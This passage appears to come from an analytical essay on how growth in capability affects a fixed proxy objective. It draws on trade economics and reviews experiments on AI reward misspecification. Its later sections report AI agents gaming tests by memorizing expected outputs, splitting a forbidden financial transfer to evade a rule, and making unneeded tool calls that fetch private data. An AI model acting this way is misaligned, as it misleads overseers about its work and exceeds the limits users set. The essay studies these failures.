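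The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning that people like one outcome gives no information about a nearly identical one. Real preferences aren't like this, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. Their Theorem 2 groups outcomes into clusters. Outcomes in the same cluster have the same value, and values are independent across clusters. The minimum has the same form, but p now refers to the most attainable cluster, which usually makes the minimum smaller. The minimum doesn't change if the world is deterministic and outcomes in the same cluster are always attainable together.

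### What wider attainability does to this minimum

Growth that makes every outcome more attainable raises p, which reduces the minimum. If p rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the minimum in the example above falls to 2.3 million bits. At first glance, such growth makes it easier to write a safe objective.

The theorem doesn't support that reading, because it gives only a necessary condition. A proxy can carry plenty of information about people's preferences and still rank the wrong outcome highest. Suppose a proxy ranks 1,000 good outcomes correctly but puts one catastrophic outcome above them all, and each outcome is independently attainable with probability p. The agent causes the catastrophe whenever it is attainable, which has probability p. If p rises from 1% to 5%, the minimum falls to a fifth of its former level, while the chance of catastrophe from this proxy rises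 fivefold.

With a better proxy, the same growth improves safety. Suppose the top 100 outcomes in the ranking are all good. When p is 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of them is attainable and the agent must choose a lower-ranked outcome. When p is 5%, that chance is about 0.6%. Growth lets the agent get closer to the top of its ranking, so the effect on safety depends on whether people ranked the right outcomes highest.

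Growth may not raise p, because p depends only on the most attainable outcome. A technology could make thousands of terrible outcomes reachable without changing p. If these outcomes lower the primordial value, D rises, but slowly. Reducing the 0.01 in the example to 0.0001 raises D from 2.3 to about 5.6 bits.

Growth can also break the theorem's assumption that people's preferences are independent of what is attainable. If every attainable outcome were safe, any proxy would do, and people wouldn't have to convey their preferences at all. A town whose pumps can't reach the aquifer is partly protected in this way, because it can't drain the aquifer. New pumps can remove that protection, and a formula that assumes independence both before and after they arrive can't show the loss.

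Marklund and colleagues offer limited capability as one remedy. They prove in Theorem 3, Goldilocks' Law, that a sufficiently limited agent can do better than the contemporary value even if people convey very little. This is the agent with optimization pressure λ, and its base distribution is spread evenly over the best policies people could choose without information. The theorem requires finite sets of policies and outcomes, and some chance that one of those uninformed policies is better than another. It doesn't guarantee that a given proxy helps at any pressure, and it doesn't provide a way to find the right level.

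The right level of λ can change when the lower bound falls. Suppose the town's agent has a λ of 1 and uses random splits of the budget as its base distribution. When the bound was 0, it left about 1 unit of water on average. With a budget of 20 and a bound of −5, it leaves about −4 units. To keep the average at 1, people would have to reduce λ to about 0.15.

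## When growth favours one good over another

Growth that favours one good over another can be enough to lower an attribute, and even U, while every lower bound stays the same and every old state remains available.

Suppose a town makes two goods, x and y, from capital and labor. A unit of x takes 2 units of capital and 1 of labor, and a unit of y takes 1 of capital and 2 of labor. The proxy is x + y, which weights the goods equally. With 150 units of each input, the optimizer makes 50 units of each good and uses all the capital and labor.

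The town then acquires 50 more units of capital. Making more x also takes labor, which is all in use, so the optimizer has to make less y. Each unit of y it gives up frees 1 unit of capital and 2 of labor. Combined with 3 units of the new capital, that is enough to make 2 more units of x, so the proxy rises by 1. The optimizer repeats this swap until the new capital runs out, at x ≈ 83.3 and y ≈ 33.3.

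| Capital | x | y | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 83.3 | 33.3 | 58.3 | 52.7 | 47.6 |
| 225 | 100 | 25 | 62.5 | 50 | 40 |
| 300 | 150 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 0 |

With 200 units of capital, people are better off if U is the geometric mean and worse off if it is the harmonic mean. With 300 units, y is 0, its lower bound, even though the proxy gives it full weight.

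This is an example of Rybczynski's theorem, from trade economics. If one input grows while the prices of the goods stay constant, the industry that relies more on that input grows by a larger proportion than the input does, and the other industry shrinks. Here capital grows by a third and x by two thirds. The proxy's fixed weights act as constant prices, and the town makes the same choices as long as neither weight is more than twice the other. If x had more than twice the weight of y, the optimizer would make no y even before the growth, so growth could not reduce y. The danger is therefore to attributes that the proxy counts.

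A fall in y isn't always a mistake. If U is the geometric mean, the best use of the new capital is 75 units of x and 37.5 of y, so people would cut y themselves. If U is the harmonic mean, they do best with about 62.1 of x and 43.9 of y, which gives a U of 51.5 and leaves about 32 units of capital idle. A floor of 50 on y would prevent the loss but make all the new capital useless.

### Immiserizing growth

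Immiserizing growth is growth that leaves a country worse off. *Immiserizing Growth* (Bhagwati, 1958) analyzed a country that sells enough of its export to affect the world price. Suppose a country sells 100 sacks of coffee at $10 each. Better seeds raise the harvest to 110 sacks, the price falls to $8, and the country's earnings drop from $1,000 to $880. No single farmer has a reason to produce less, because one farm's harvest barely affects the price.

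Bhagwati shows that this can happen only if foreign demand is inelastic, as in the coffee example, or if, at constant prices, growth reduces the country's production of the goods it imports. Rybczynski's theorem shows how the second condition can arise.

In 1967, Johnson found another case, that of a country with a tariff that is too small to affect world prices. Suppose the town is such a country and imports some x. A unit of x costs 0.4 units of y on the world market, but a 150% tariff raises its home price to 1. Producers respond to home prices, so they make the same choices as the optimizer with equal weights. But world prices determine what the country can buy abroad, and at those prices its output is worth 0.4 × 50 + 50 = 70 units of y before the growth and 66.7 after it. Each swap adds two units of x and removes one of y, so growth of this kind lowers the country's income whenever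 the tariff exceeds 100%.

*Two Notes on Tariffs, Distortions and Growth* explains that the loss occurs only over a certain range, which depends on the degree of protection. In the example, the loss stops at 300 units of capital, when the country reaches the corner where it makes only x and its output is worth 60. A better method of making x can then only raise the country's income, just as growth had to raise U when the optimizer was already at a corner with a single mentioned attribute.

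With real tariffs, the effect seems to be rare. Tokarick (2016), in *Should Countries Worry About Immiserizing Growth?*, derived the exact condition for Johnson's case with any number of goods and simulated 20 countries. In the simulations, only Tunisia lost from growth in an input specific to one of its import industries. But tariffs above 100% are unusual, while a proxy's weights could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

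Bhagwati (1969), in *The Generalized Theory of Distortions and Welfare*, traced all these cases to a single cause, distortion. A distortion is a gap between the prices people respond to and the trade-offs their country faces, or anything else that keeps the country off its efficient frontier. Growth can make a country worse off under every kind of distortion, whether a market failure or a government policy causes it, unless the best available policy corrects the distortion both before and after the growth.

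U equals the best possible U minus the ideal loss, so growth lowers U when it increases the ideal loss by more than it raises the best possible U. In the town with the harmonic mean, 50 units of new capital raise the best possible U by about 1.5 and the ideal loss from 0 to about 3.9, so U falls by about 2.4.

The ideal loss was zero before the growth, so anyone who tested the proxy then would have found nothing wrong with it. Bhagwati mentions a similar case, in which a country's tariff is ideal before the country grows but not afterwards.

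### Wrong prices and wrong proxy weights

A competitive industry facing fixed prices makes the mix of goods worth most at those prices, so prices act like proxy weights. A tariff gives a good too much weight, and a good without a price has a weight of zero, like an omitted attribute.

Other results of Bhagwati's carry over. Reducing a distortion helps if it is the only one (with an exception for some unusual goods), but it may do harm if there are others. Suppose people value output, water and wildlife equally, U is the sum of the three quantities, and the squares of those quantities can't add up to more than 100. A proxy with weights of 2, 2 and 1 gives a U of 16.7. Correcting only the weight on output, so that the weights are 1, 2 and 1, lowers U to 16.3. Correcting the weight on water too raises U to 17.3.

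Bhagwati also considers a country that wants to keep producing a certain amount of some good, perhaps for defense. If the country subsidizes that production directly, growth can't hurt it. If it uses a tariff, growth may hurt it, because a tariff also distorts what people buy. This is an argument for putting a floor on the attribute itself rather than on something related to it.

The analogy has limits. In the coffee example, foreign buyers gain from the lower price, whereas nobody gains when the optimizer cuts y too far. Market prices can also adjust, unlike the weights of a fixed proxy. If the town couldn't trade, y would become more expensive as it grew scarce, and producers would make more of it. Finally, Bhagwati's remedy is a tax or subsidy aimed at the source of the distortion. To set it, a government has to know the right price, which is hardly possible for an attribute that nobody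 can measure.

### When the optimizer also chooses the research

In these examples, new capital and better seeds arrived without anyone choosing them. In reality, someone decides which technologies to improve, and economists call the study of these decisions directed technical change. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes a price effect, which draws research towards whatever is scarce, and a market size effect, which draws it towards whatever is abundant. Neither effect helps a good that the proxy omits, because the optimizer places no value on that good however scarce it gets.

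Suppose the town has 10 units of resources to divide between output and clean water, and each unit produces one unit of either. Each year's research can raise productivity by 10% in one of the two. An optimizer that counts only output makes no water and does no research on it, so the frontier moves out only for output. The table shows how much output people would then have to give up to bring water back, and the highest U they could reach if they replaced the proxy with U, assuming U is the harmonic mean.

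| Years of research | Output lost per unit of water restored | Best U after research on output only | Best U after research on both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 24 | 9.8 | 11.5 | 15.7 |
| 48 | 97 | 16.5 | 49.2 |

One-sided research doesn't lower U while the optimizer stays at the corner, but it limits what people can gain by correcting the proxy later. In this example, the best U cannot exceed 20 without research on water. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution. If U were the geometric mean, both kinds of research would give the same best U. If the goods were substitutes, one-sided research would give a higher best U.

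Research can also reduce the supply of a good that the proxy counts. Bhagwati's 1958 paper reports Johnson's proposition that if one industry becomes more efficient and prices stay constant, the other must produce less. Suppose the original town, where x² + y² ≤ 100, has a proxy of x + y and makes 7.07 units of each good. If output technology has the slightest lead, the optimizer gains more by improving it further, so all the research goes there. After 12 years the town has 29.9 units of output and 3.0 of water, and the harmonic mean has dropped from 7.07 to 5.5. If research had alternated between the two technologies, the town would have had 12.5 units of each good.

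*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) applies this reasoning to energy. Without government intervention, researchers choose to improve dirty technology rather than clean, because it starts ahead and has the larger market. This leads to environmental disaster. But if clean inputs can readily replace dirty ones, a temporary policy is enough to prevent it, because researchers will choose clean technology on their own once it is far enough ahead.

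The longer the government delays the temporary policy, the longer the policy has to last. Suppose dirty technology is 20% more productive than clean technology, and a year of research improves either by 10%. If the government redirects research now, clean technology overtakes dirty technology after 2 years. If it waits 24 years while dirty technology keeps improving, clean technology then takes 26 years to catch up.

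An optimizer whose proxy measures only output will protect the environment if the clean method is also the more productive one. Acemoglu and colleagues find that this doesn't work if clean and dirty inputs are poor substitutes. Policy then has to be permanent to prevent environmental disaster, and if the inputs are complements, only an end to long-run growth prevents it.

### How far markets misdirect research

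In markets, profit is the proxy that guides much research. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) reviews evidence that inventors respond to prices and market size. After the Dust Bowl ruined soils in the American Midwest, research shifted towards the crops that had suffered most, as the price effect predicts. But inventors neglect needs that bring in little money. Medical research responds to the burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones, and new crop varieties mostly resist the pests of rich countries. One study Acemoglu cites estimates that better-directed research could raise world farm output by about 58%.

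Acemoglu also estimates how far the direction of research is from the best one. Suppose one of two technologies does harm that the market ignores, and this harm cancels a fraction τ of the benefit from improving it. If profit margins are equal, the best ratio of the harmful technology to the harmless one is the market's ratio multiplied by

(1 − τ)^(σ/(1 − δσ)).

Here σ is an elasticity of substitution that is higher when the products of one technology can more easily replace those of the other, and δ measures how much past progress in a technology helps further progress in the same one. The formula holds only if δσ is below 1. If δσ is above 1, research eventually goes to only one technology.

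In the energy example, τ is 0.13, σ is 2.73 and δ is 0.19, so the formula gives about 0.45 (the paper reports 0.44). Ignoring harm worth 13% of the benefit makes the ratio of dirty to clean technology more than twice what would be best. A small error in the weights causes a large error in the direction of research because inventors switch easily and early leads reinforce themselves.

That value of τ counts only climate damage to the United States. With worldwide damage it is 0.94, and the best policy would nearly eliminate fossil-fuel technology. In health care, the distortion arises because profit margins are higher on cures than on prevention. The best ratio of curative to preventive technology is about 0.43 to 0.45 times the actual ratio, and the misdirection is equivalent to losing 5% to 6% of health care consumption. For automation, the best ratio is about 0.8 times the actual one, and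 the loss is about 1%. Acemoglu calls these estimates suggestive, and the figures for harm and profit margins are especially uncertain.

### Progress in taking from others

Technology can also help people take what others have made. Glode and Ordoñez (2022), in *Technological Progress and Rent Seeking*, model two rival firms that divide their resources between creating surplus and capturing each other's. The surplus is the value a firm creates, and capture includes lawsuits, copying a rival's products and some kinds of speculative trading. Each firm's payoff is

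own surplus × (1 − share the rival takes) + rival's surplus × share the firm takes.

If both firms get better at creating surplus, the split of resources between production and capture doesn't change. Each firm gains more from its own production, but it can also take more from its rival, and both gains grow in the same proportion. If both get even slightly better at capture, they shift resources towards it, however much their production has improved.

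The result assumes that the firms are alike and progress reaches both equally, that each activity has diminishing returns, and that capture only transfers surplus. It also assumes that better technology multiplies the results of each activity by a common factor, though Glode and Ordoñez show that one other standard form gives the same result.

In their numerical example, each firm has 25 units of resources. Spending z units on creation yields a surplus of φ × z/(1 + z), and spending z units on capture takes a share φ × z/(1 + z) of the rival's surplus. Technology, φ, improves both activities equally. Solving their equations gives these values:

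| Technology φ | Resources spent on capture | Surplus per firm | Surplus per firm without capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 48% | 0.464 | 0.481 |
| 0.75 | 61% | 0.680 | 0.721 |
| 0.97 | 79% | 0.817 | 0.933 |
| 1.00 | 83% | 0.808 | 0.962 |

Progress raises the surplus for most of the range, then lowers it slightly at the end. Capture also uses up a growing share of what progress could have added, which is a larger effect than this final decline. If capture's φ rose from 0.5 to 1 while production stayed the same, the surplus would fall by 13%, and productivity in production would have to rise by 15% to make up for it.

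Glode and Ordoñez point to growth in the number of lawyers, patent suits and hedge-fund assets. These trends fit the model but don't test it, since they could have many other causes. An earlier growth model in *Rent Seeking/Corruption and Growth* (Angeletos and Kollintzas, 2000) similarly implies that higher returns to capital can reduce growth and welfare by encouraging more rent seeking.

As with the fishing fleets, this problem comes from competition, so a single owner of both firms would spend nothing on capture. A single optimizer may still be able to fake its score, but the result applies there only if faking inflates the score in proportion to real production. If faking adds a separate amount to the score, progress in real production draws resources away from faking.

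### When progress spills over

Progress in producing a mentioned good can also increase the supply of an omitted one. Suppose a new factory process returns 0.1 units of clean water for every unit of output, at no extra cost. The proxy still ignores water, but the optimizer now gains nothing by removing it. If the town started with 5 units of each good and U is the harmonic mean, U returns to its starting value when output reaches 27.5, and water returns to 5 units when output reaches 50. Without the by-product, U at the corner could not rise above twice the lower bound, however much the town grew.

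Like the protection of the workers' health, this lasts only until engineers find a slightly more productive process that returns no water.

Knowledge can also spill over, as in Acemoglu's 2023 model, where progress in each technology depends partly on how advanced the other is. If output technology is 9.8 times as advanced as water technology and δ is 0, a given research effort improves water technology by a percentage about 3.1 times as large as it would if the two were level. But if no researchers work on water, water technology doesn't improve at all. The spillover therefore makes it easier to catch up after people correct the proxy, but it doesn't bring the water back while the optimizer ignores it.

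Spillovers can also do harm. Acemoglu gives the example of the chemists Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch, whose work in the early twentieth century led both to synthetic fertilizer, which greatly increased crop yields, and to the mass production of more powerful explosives.

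## Experiments that raise capability while the proxy stays fixed

Most of the conclusions so far come from small sets of equations. Researchers can check some of them on AI systems by holding a proxy fixed, making a system more capable, and measuring the qualities the proxy omits. But a system can become more capable either through growth, meaning it gains new actions, tools or resources, or through harder optimization, which is usually all that a larger neural network or longer training provides. Many experiments count both as capability, and most vary only how hard the system optimizes.

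### Traffic, an epidemic and a video game

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents by trial and error in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetes patient, and the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxies and judged each agent by a separate true reward, which plays the role of U. Some proxies gave a goal the wrong weight, some replaced a goal with a related measure, and one measured traffic on only part of the road network.

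The experiments mainly varied the size of the agent's network, by factors of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks tended to score higher on the proxy. True reward fell under five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five it dropped abruptly once the network reached a certain size.

One traffic proxy rewards high average speed, although people care about journey time. The agent controls a car that must merge onto a highway from a ramp. An agent with a small network merges and slows the other cars slightly, while one with a large network stops the car on the ramp. Stopping leaves the car's passengers stuck but keeps average speed high, because the far more numerous highway cars keep moving fast. The small network could also have stopped the car, so only the optimizer differs between the two cases.

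The COVID-19 proxy is closest to the town's because it completely omits one attribute, the political cost of restrictions. It includes public health and the economy. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, when hospitals showed few signs of an outbreak. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but at a political cost.

Only one set of runs clearly expanded the actions available to the agent. Pan and colleagues rounded the acceleration that the traffic agent chose to the nearest multiple of a step size, then made the step smaller without changing the network. This keeps all the old actions available only if the new step divides the old one evenly. As the step got smaller, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.

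This result differs from the town's, where the optimizer always uses a larger budget to raise the proxy. The traffic agent's proxy score barely rose, yet people were still worse off. The new actions may have made worse states reachable at the same proxy score. Or the finer controls may have changed what the agent learned, which a test with one environment and one network size can't rule out.

Another set of runs is harder to classify. Pan and colleagues increased random testing for COVID-19, so the agent knew more about infections. The agent had no new actions, but it could make plans that depended on the better information. The proxy reward again changed little, and the true reward fell slightly.

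Greater capability also raised the true reward in one case. A Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks shot less but flew further, so they collected more points for passing checkpoints. The proxy omitted the score, but the score rose as a by-product of survival, much as clean water increased in the factory process that returned some water with every unit of output.

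### Optimizing harder against a stand-in for people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied harder optimization with the feasible set unchanged. Developers often train language models against a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they called the gold reward. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

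They then optimized answers against a proxy in two ways. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases, they measured the distance d from the original model as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and found that the gold reward followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

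Here α reflects the early gain and β how fast further optimization erodes it. Both curves rise and then fall. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and returns to zero at d = 5, or about 200 billion. Best-of-n therefore overshoots slowly as the number of answers grows. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

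Larger reward models and more training data raised the gold reward. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

Later work has extended these results without changing the main findings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the amount of preference data.

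### More capable models under the same reward

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares model sizes more cleanly. It trained language models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, using the same weak verifier, a model that checks answers against a list of criteria. A panel of reference models judged the answers separately. The three models reached similar scores with the verifier, and the larger ones did better with the panel. But among the criteria the verifier newly credited, the share the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate at every size. Training too long lowered the reward on which verifier and panel agreed by only 0.45% to 1.81%, measured from the best version of a model to the final one.

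*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and found that larger models exploited flaws in the reward less often. The lowest rate was 11.9%, for the largest model with the better reward design and clean data. With the weaker design, the reward still pointed in the wrong direction at 32 billion parameters. Increasing model size made up for some of the reward's faults, but less than improving the reward did.

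Programming gives a more direct measure of what a proxy omits. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see and run tests that each covered a single feature. Hidden tests combined the same features, as real users would. The pass rate on the visible tests is the proxy, and the amount by which it exceeds the hidden pass rate measures how far it overstates the program's quality.

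Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests. Stronger models passed more of the hidden tests, so the gap between visible and hidden results shrank with capability, though it didn't disappear. The systems tested, including GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the strongest available, so the gap may be smaller now.

Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap. On one task, writing a C compiler, a search produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The same search also produced a program that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones because it had memorized the expected outputs. The search selected this program even though the real compiler was still available, so the loss came entirely from harder optimization.

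Some of the gap seems to reflect inability instead of neglect, and a better proxy helps only if the agent can do what that proxy rewards. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, in effect adding an omitted quality to the proxy. The gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on a database task, but it rose by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others.

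Comparing finished products gives weaker evidence, because they differ in training as well as size. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models in simulated economic settings. GPT-5.4 broke explicit rules in 3.5% of cases, compared with 22.3% for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and its discrimination rate was 1.0% versus 28.6%. Their rates of privacy violations were almost identical, at 33.0% and 32.6%. GLM-5 had the lowest rates of rule-breaking and discrimination but the highest rate of privacy violations, at 41.7%. More capable models can thus do much better on some qualities the proxy omits and no better on others.

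*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of this literature, declines to infer any general effect of scale from comparisons between models. That seems right, especially since some effects may have thresholds. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that in its coding environment, visible exploitation appeared only above a certain model size, once models had also begun to predict what the evaluator would accept. Trends among smaller models wouldn't have revealed this exploitation or the abrupt drops in the traffic simulations.

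Optimizing one quality doesn't always destroy another that a model has already learned. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) started from the hypothesis that training agents to be helpful would dramatically reduce their safety, but its title indicates that safety training may survive. In the model of *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium*, an agent whose safety training survived would still give safety, the unscored quality, a weight above zero.

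### More tools and larger budgets

The experiments most like growth give an agent more resources. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) asked research agents to write reports with citations and varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant, and whether it supported the claim. The table gives the share of citations that passed the last check.

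| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every budget, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant. A reader who checked only those two things would not have noticed that accuracy fell sharply.

This looks like an omitted attribute falling as the budget grows, but there are other explanations. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, a capability limit that can occur without a faulty proxy. They didn't train the agents on a reward, and they instructed them to search to a minimum depth, so an agent with a large budget wasn't entirely free to stop early. The number of supported claims can also rise while their share falls. If a report had 10 citations at 78.6% accuracy and a longer one had 60 at 16.7%, supported claims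 would rise from about 8 to 10, although the longer report would also contain 50 unsupported ones.

More searching can also improve a quality that nobody scores. *W&D* (2026) let research agents run several searches at once. For a question about women's share of parliamentary seats in Northern Africa, an agent that searched in parallel chose an official United Nations report, while an agent limited to one search at a time relied on an unofficial database and got the answer wrong. Credible sources help produce correct answers, so an agent that pursues accuracy has a reason to look for them, just as the town's optimizer had a reason to keep workers healthy. But the evidence is thin because it comes from reading individual transcripts.

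Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OverAct*, directly varied the number of tools offered to agents, between 4 and 48, while keeping the requests the same. The agents answered requests in eight areas, including banking and health care, by calling tools that return private data. The omitted quality is restraint. For example, an agent asked for a bank balance should fetch the balance and leave the transaction history alone.

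The ratio of tools called to tools needed rose as the pool grew, reaching 1.97 with 24 tools, and then leveled off at about 2.00 with 36. The leveling off may be partly due to the design, because each area has only six tools. At least three quarters of a pool of 24 therefore come from other areas, and an agent looking up a bank balance has little reason to call a tool that controls the lights.

Unneeded calls did not level off in a second test, in which Zhang and colleagues gave the agents a list of permitted tools padded with unnecessary ones. These calls rose roughly in proportion to the padding, while the agents kept calling the tools they needed. Perhaps agents treat a listed tool as one the user expects them to use. Reviewers of 340 unneeded calls from the main experiment considered 71% unwanted and 12% welcome, so an unneeded call isn't always a loss.

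*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents with and without the ability to carry out financial transactions. Some agents with this ability split a forbidden transfer into several permitted ones to fulfill the user's request, although nobody had told them to evade the rule. The study covers one type of task and two small models, which failed in different ways.

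Experiments can also remove options instead of adding them. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) restricted the environment in which agents worked and protected it better. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% and 82.8%), so these agents could do without the options they lost.

Some new options are protective. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) let agents quit a task when continuing might do harm. Safety improved substantially when the instructions also specified when to quit. Those instructions changed the goal as well as the set of actions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the larger set alone.

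### A test of the tool-count prediction

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang predict that the qualities nobody evaluates will get worse if the same model receives more tools. They suggest testing this by varying the number of tools and measuring those qualities, but leave controlled experiments to future work.

No published experiment seems to have raised capability while holding a trained reward fixed. Zhang and colleagues come closest, and the leveling off they found doesn't fit a distortion that keeps growing. But they measured one omitted quality in agents that hadn't been trained on the requests, so they didn't test the theory's mechanism, in which agents respond to an evaluation.

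Zhao and colleagues provide indirect evidence on coverage. Their short tasks average 5,100 lines of code and 53 visible tests, while their long tasks average 45,600 lines and 54 tests, so the number of tests per thousand lines falls from about 10 to 1.2. Large gaps also become much more common over this range, with the 90th percentile of the gap rising by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code. Like Wang and Huang, they argue that connections between parts multiply faster than tests of single features. However, long programs are also harder to write, and length explains only about a fifth of the variation.

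A proper test would start with one model and one set of tasks that can be solved with four tools. The researchers would then add tools in stages, up to, say, 64, and never remove any. If a fifth of all pairs of tools interact, Wang and Huang's formula gives about 5 dimensions of quality with 4 tools and 467 with 64. An evaluation that always scores four dimensions would cover 77% of them at the start and less than 1% at the end.

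At each stage, the researchers would train one copy of the model on the fixed reward and leave another untrained. Without the untrained copy, they couldn't tell whether a decline came from training on the reward or from the model's difficulty handling more tools. Suppose that as tools are added, the accuracy of citations, which the reward ignores, falls from 80% to 70% in the untrained copy and from 78% to 50% in the trained one. The drop is 10 points without the training and 28 with it, so 18 points would be due to the reward.

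*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a model to use chemistry tools with a reward that counted only whether it called the right ones. The model learned to call every tool. With the same model and tools, a reward that also penalized unnecessary calls brought the average number of calls to within 0.1 of the correct 3.15.

Three further comparisons would make the result easier to interpret:

- Half of the added tools should be useless for the tasks. If these do as much damage as the useful ones, a long list of tools is enough to cause the problem, whether or not the tools interact.
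- One trained copy should also receive a reward for the omitted qualities. If they recover, the model was able to protect them and had no reason to. If they don't, it may lack the ability, as on the C compiler task.
- The researchers should try both a fixed reward for each scored quality and a fixed total reward. In the worked example with square-root returns, the loss eventually shrank in the first case and kept growing in the second.

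Experimenters should report both the qualities the proxy omits and how well the model completes the tasks. Otherwise they could detect a decline in those qualities without knowing whether users were worse off.

### From the laboratory to an economy

Even a good result from this test would transfer poorly to an economy, because the experimenter chooses which qualities the proxy omits and has to measure a quality to report that it fell. The designers could therefore have put the hidden tests, the gold reward and the count of unneeded calls in the proxy. The town's hardest problem was an attribute that nobody could measure, and no experiment of this kind can include one.

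The lower bounds in these experiments are artificial too. A pass rate can't go below zero, and a simulated epidemic ends when the researchers reset it. An experiment can therefore show that an agent pushes a quality down, but the recorded loss can't exceed what the setup allows. It can't be used to estimate how far new technology might lower the bound outside the laboratory, where some losses, such as salt contamination of an aquifer, can be permanent.

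The experimenter also chooses how capability grows, offering 48 tools instead of 4 and keeping everything else the same. In an economy, the optimizer may direct the research that drives growth, competitors respond, and prices change. Agents already have some influence over their own feasible sets. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools, notes that AI systems expand what they can do without further human effort when they create their own tools.

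Finally, the experimenter decides what counts as better for people. In the insulin simulation, Pan and colleagues made the proxy a measure of health risk and the true reward the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much more insulin that treatment became more expensive, which the researchers counted as a fall in true reward. A patient with good insurance might consider it an improvement. Most of the newer studies avoid this problem by reporting each quality separately, but separate scores don't show whether a gain in one quality makes up for a loss in another. To find out, researchers would have to ask users to choose between complete results, such as a short report with accurate citations and a longer one with many errors.
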